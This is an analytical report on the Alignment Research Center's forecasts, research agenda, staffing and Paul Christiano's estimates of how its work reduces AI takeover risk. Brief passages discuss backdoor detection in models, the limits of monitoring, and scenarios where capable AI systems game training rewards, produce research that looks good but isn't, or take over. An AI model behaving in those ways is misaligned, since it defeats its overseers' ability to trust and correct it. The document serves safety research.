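ARC has made forecasts about its own work since its first report, several of them with dates. It missed most of the early ones, which concerned a general theory of explanation. It has done better since adopting the narrower goal of beating random sampling. Its latest forecast is that, if the bet is going to fail, ARC will have a good chance of knowing by mid-2027.

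### Deadlines that slipped

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues gave themselves a 25% chance of major progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. By the end of 2022 they had no solution, though they had settled on a preferred approach. This tells us little about their judgement, because an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made firmer forecasts in November 2022, when it divided its plan into three parts. It was spending about a third of its research time on defining heuristic arguments, and hoped to publish a better estimation algorithm soon. It was spending another third on using such arguments to detect anomalies, starting with backdoors in models simple enough for covariance propagation to describe. The last part was finding explanations, and ARC thought there was "a good chance" that neither its plan nor any other could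 do this. Around the same time, it expected significant progress on everything else within six months.

Six months later would have been mid-2023, but ARC's next paper on estimators appeared in autumn 2024. It proposed properties that a good estimator might have, but did not give an estimator that had them. The paper on backdoors, also from 2024, solved a version of the detection problem. But its defence uses no explanations, and the paper rules out an efficient defence for general circuits.

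ARC had also described a partial success that it would consider an exciting contribution. If finding explanations turned out to be the only obstacle, it would have reduced eliciting latent knowledge to a purely algorithmic problem. It can't claim this yet, because it hasn't finished the other two jobs either.

By June 2023, ARC was reporting that its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It had offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two of these problems. ARC said entrants sent in useful work but no complete solution.

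### The map of October 2024

In October 2024 ARC published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Hilton's overview with the diagram that Vaintrob criticized. The diagram's top goal is scalable alignment, meaning methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable. Eliciting latent knowledge and alignment robustness feed directly into that goal. Alignment robustness means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want when its inputs no longer resemble its training data.

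An arrow in the diagram means that solving one problem should help solve another. Hilton gave no odds or dates for solving the problems, but he noted that in some places ARC would have to solve all the supporting problems, while in others any one of them would be enough.

He did list seven open problems, which makes it possible to check what became of them:

| Open problem in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
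|---|---|
| Measuring the quality of an explanation | ARC now asks whether an explanation helps an estimator match sampling |
| Concentrating on dangerous behaviour (capacity allocation) | Christiano dropped this for purely computational systems, where ARC wants to explain everything |
| Cherry-picked explanations that bias an estimate | ARC conjectures that a program watching the training can write advice that gives accurate estimates on average |
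| The form an explanation should take | ARC's best guess is a kind of compression, but it has no worked example on a trained network |
| Formal properties that explanations should satisfy | No known estimator has all the properties ARC wants, and Hilton thinks ARC spent too long on them |
| Whether every behaviour has an explanation | ARC published a formal conjecture in 2025, which nobody has settled |
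| Facts that come only from data | ARC has an outline but has spent very little time on it |

ARC has solved none of the seven questions outright. It replaced the first two, which may have been right because the new questions are clearer. But progress is hard to measure from one overview to the next, because each starts from a new list.

### Faster progress on a narrower problem

In November 2025 Neyman wrote on the Alignment Research Center's blog that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. ARC's earlier pace had been slow. Neyman credited the improvement mostly to the new goal of beating sampling.

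Neyman listed three results that ARC hoped to publish in the coming months. ARC published two of them in May 2026, the methods for random products and the algorithm for wide networks with random weights, and the algorithm performed well in experiments. The third concerned networks with a trained second layer, where ARC had only a partial solution. Neyman had also suggested extending the work to random transformers and random recurrent networks. By 12 November 2026, ARC's blog had no posts on these extensions or on the third result.

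The Alignment Research Center's next overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, came out around June 2026. In it, Mike Winer gave his own view, not the whole organisation's. He wrote that the matching sampling principle gave ARC concrete technical problems, and that solving them clarified the larger picture, which led to more technical progress. He thought this had changed the agenda so much that neither Hilton's overview nor Matolcsi's critique covered much of what ARC now considers central.

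Winer names five ingredients that the plan needs, one of them optional:

- **Estimators that work without sampling.** This is where ARC has its results, and Winer calls the algorithm for random networks one of the "crown jewels".
- **Ways to detect structure and turn it into advice.** Winer admits to many half-baked thoughts here.
- **Real-world inputs.** ARC has a series of technical questions that it hasn't got around to.
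- **Something to align to.** Winer considers this the most neglected part.
- **Anomaly detection (optional).** This is mostly on hold.

By mid-2026 ARC had substantial results on one ingredient, nearly all of them for random objects. That ingredient is also the easiest to delegate. Winer suggests asking one academic to extend the work to transformers and another to think about Turing machines (abstract models of general-purpose computers), and says ARC still learns important lessons from each new kind of network. More people would therefore speed up the part that is already most advanced, while the parts ARC has barely started still depend on a few researchers who know the agenda well.

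### A very small organisation

ARC has always been very small. *ARC is hiring*, a recruitment notice for early 2022, lists two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. The EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry records a little over $260,000 in funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July of that year. In June 2023 the theory team had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Hilton, according to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*.

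| Year | Researchers | Main research published |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano announced ARC in April | The report on eliciting latent knowledge |
| 2022 | Two, early in the year | One paper on heuristic arguments and several posts on anomaly detection |
| 2023 | Three permanent members in June | Nothing that Hilton included in his 2024 list of ARC's most significant work |
| 2024 | ARC paused hiring in January | Three papers and two long posts |
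| 2025 | One to ten, by an outside estimate | The no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle |
| 2026 | Five full-time, after Christiano's return | Two papers, the AlgZoo models, methods for random products and a public contest |

The gap in 2023 is partly due to a delay in writing up results. Hilton later explained that the 2024 paper on estimators mostly covers work from 2023.

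ARC also housed ARC Evals, a team that evaluated AI models. It became the independent organisation METR, according to *Paul Christiano*, METR's page about its former adviser. Matolcsi, who worked on the theory side, says that the two teams shared an organisation only for convenience and that their work was completely separate. METR is now much better known, but its output is not evidence for or against heuristic arguments.

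Christiano left in 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton served as executive director before Christiano returned in the summer of 2026, and is now vice-president of research. ARC lists Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer as its other full-time researchers, along with one person in operations. It no longer lists Xu or Neyman.

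Few outsiders have judged ARC's pace, and most of those who know the work well have been its employees or guests. Matolcsi was sceptical when he left in January 2025, before ARC switched to its new goal. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a physicist's two-week visit in late 2025, which left him impressed. He compared ARC to a university computer science lab, with projects, regular meetings about bottlenecks, papers and talks. He liked that the agenda has a clear account of how it could help align even superintelligent systems, and that researchers can work on it through toy problems. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of a survey of the field, lists four outputs for 2025 without rating them: two by Neyman, Matolcsi's critique, and Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on wide networks.

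### Christiano's odds

Christiano announced his return in *Returning to ARC*, probably in June or July 2026. In early June, his profile on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, still described him as having previously run ARC. By 22 July, he was calling himself ARC's executive director on his own website.

He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Achieving them would mean that ARC could automatically and efficiently find explanations of trained models, including models trained on real-world data. These explanations would support accurate estimates, including answers to questions that sampling can't settle but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

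He then estimates that ARC's work over the next few years reduces the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent" in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. In that example, the work has a one in 250 chance of preventing a takeover.

Christiano doesn't show the calculation, but it must look roughly like this:

risk removed = total risk × chance of success × share of the risk that success would remove × share of the credit due to working now.

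With a total risk of 20% and a 10% chance of success, the last two factors must multiply to about 0.2 to give 0.4 percentage points. For example, success might halve the risk, with 40% of the credit due to ARC's starting now. The required product would be slightly lower because he also counts some smaller ways the work could help. He says only that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that working now makes success significantly more likely.

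Because the factors multiply, an error in any of them changes the answer in proportion. If ARC's chance of success is 1%, the risk falls only from 20% to 19.96%. The 10% combines several guesses. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations is feasible. If we put these at 90% and 45%, the chance that both are true is about 40%. To reach 10%, ARC would then need about a one-in-four chance of developing working methods in time. That seems optimistic for a team of five that can't yet explain a network with 432 weights, though Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly.

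The most visible change since the summer is in how much time ARC may have. In a November podcast interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. If he is right about the pace, ARC could reach its deadline at about the same time as it first learns clearly whether its plan works.

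Christiano expects that verdict because ARC now has a specific technical bet that can fail. If it does fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between early and mid-2027. Earlier, ARC had said only that it would continue with this kind of theory until it became more pessimistic about tractability or grew enough to branch out. The new statement is an improvement, but Christiano doesn't say which result would count as failure.

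### Why take a long shot?

Christiano's case for ARC starts from a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In his sense, the methods break down when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

He thinks such failures would happen together. Much current research tries to adjust training so that models generalize well. All of that research would fail at once if capable models always learned to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjusted it. Monitoring works only while people can recognize malicious behaviour when someone points it out to them. Better detection of misalignment doesn't fix it.

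Existing work would then mainly buy time. Christiano expects it to buy months or years, and thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not. He imagines a chaotic period in which people are overwhelmed by immediate threats and AI systems still produce conceptual research that looks good but isn't, so he wants to prepare an alternative now. As evidence that thinking ahead can work, he points out that an essay he wrote in 2016, before transformers existed, described the AI of 2026 fairly well.

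ARC's approach is meant to survive the breakdown because it doesn't depend on how training generalizes. With other methods, developers train a model on situations they can produce and hope it behaves well elsewhere. ARC wants to estimate what a model would do in situations nobody can produce, then train on that estimate.

Christiano himself has made one of the main arguments against the project. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could be made to work, but that an AI takeover would happen anyway because developers applied them badly. More work on those methods could substantially reduce the risk without anyone having to solve an open problem first.

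How much this weakens the case depends on the 20–30% figure. Suppose that ARC's methods would help only if existing methods broke down, and that half of all breakdowns would end in a takeover. A 25% chance of breakdown would then contribute 12.5 points of risk. A 10% chance of removing all of that risk would reduce it by at most 1.25 points in expectation, well above Christiano's 0.4. With a 5% chance of breakdown, the maximum would be 0.25 points, and his figure would be too high.

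One reader argued that the chance of existing methods breaking down is much higher. He thought most of what people call alignment research is just reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique companies now use has any chance of scaling further. Christiano replied that he does count such reinforcement learning as an existing method, and thinks it more likely to work than the reader does. If the reader is right, a backup plan is more valuable, but ARC is no more likely to have one ready in time.

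Christiano closes by arguing that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed. Fifty independent projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would lower it from 20% to about 7%. This supports pursuing many long shots, but ARC is worth including only if its odds are roughly what he says.

### Automating the research

ARC has been looking for ways to automate its work since at least April 2025, when it was inviting expressions of interest from automation engineers. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano advertised for an automation lead. He wrote that language models could increasingly do ARC's technical work, but that for now this meant researchers were relying heavily on AI assistance. The lead would build better tools, get access to models and computing power, and make sure that ARC was automating itself as quickly as possible.

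Help from AI systems could matter more than hiring. A team of five has little chance of working through every kind of network by hand, but a program can check whether an algorithm beats sampling, and the public contest showed that language models can run most of the experiments. An internal OpenAI model has already refuted a stronger form of the matching sampling principle. It is less clear how much models can help with the questions that ARC can't yet state precisely, such as what advice about a trained network should contain. Christiano expects AI systems to be worst at this sort of conceptual work, where ARC has made the least progress.

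His time is limited too. He said in the summer that ARC's research would be his main focus for the next six months, but he also works one day a week for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By early September he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.
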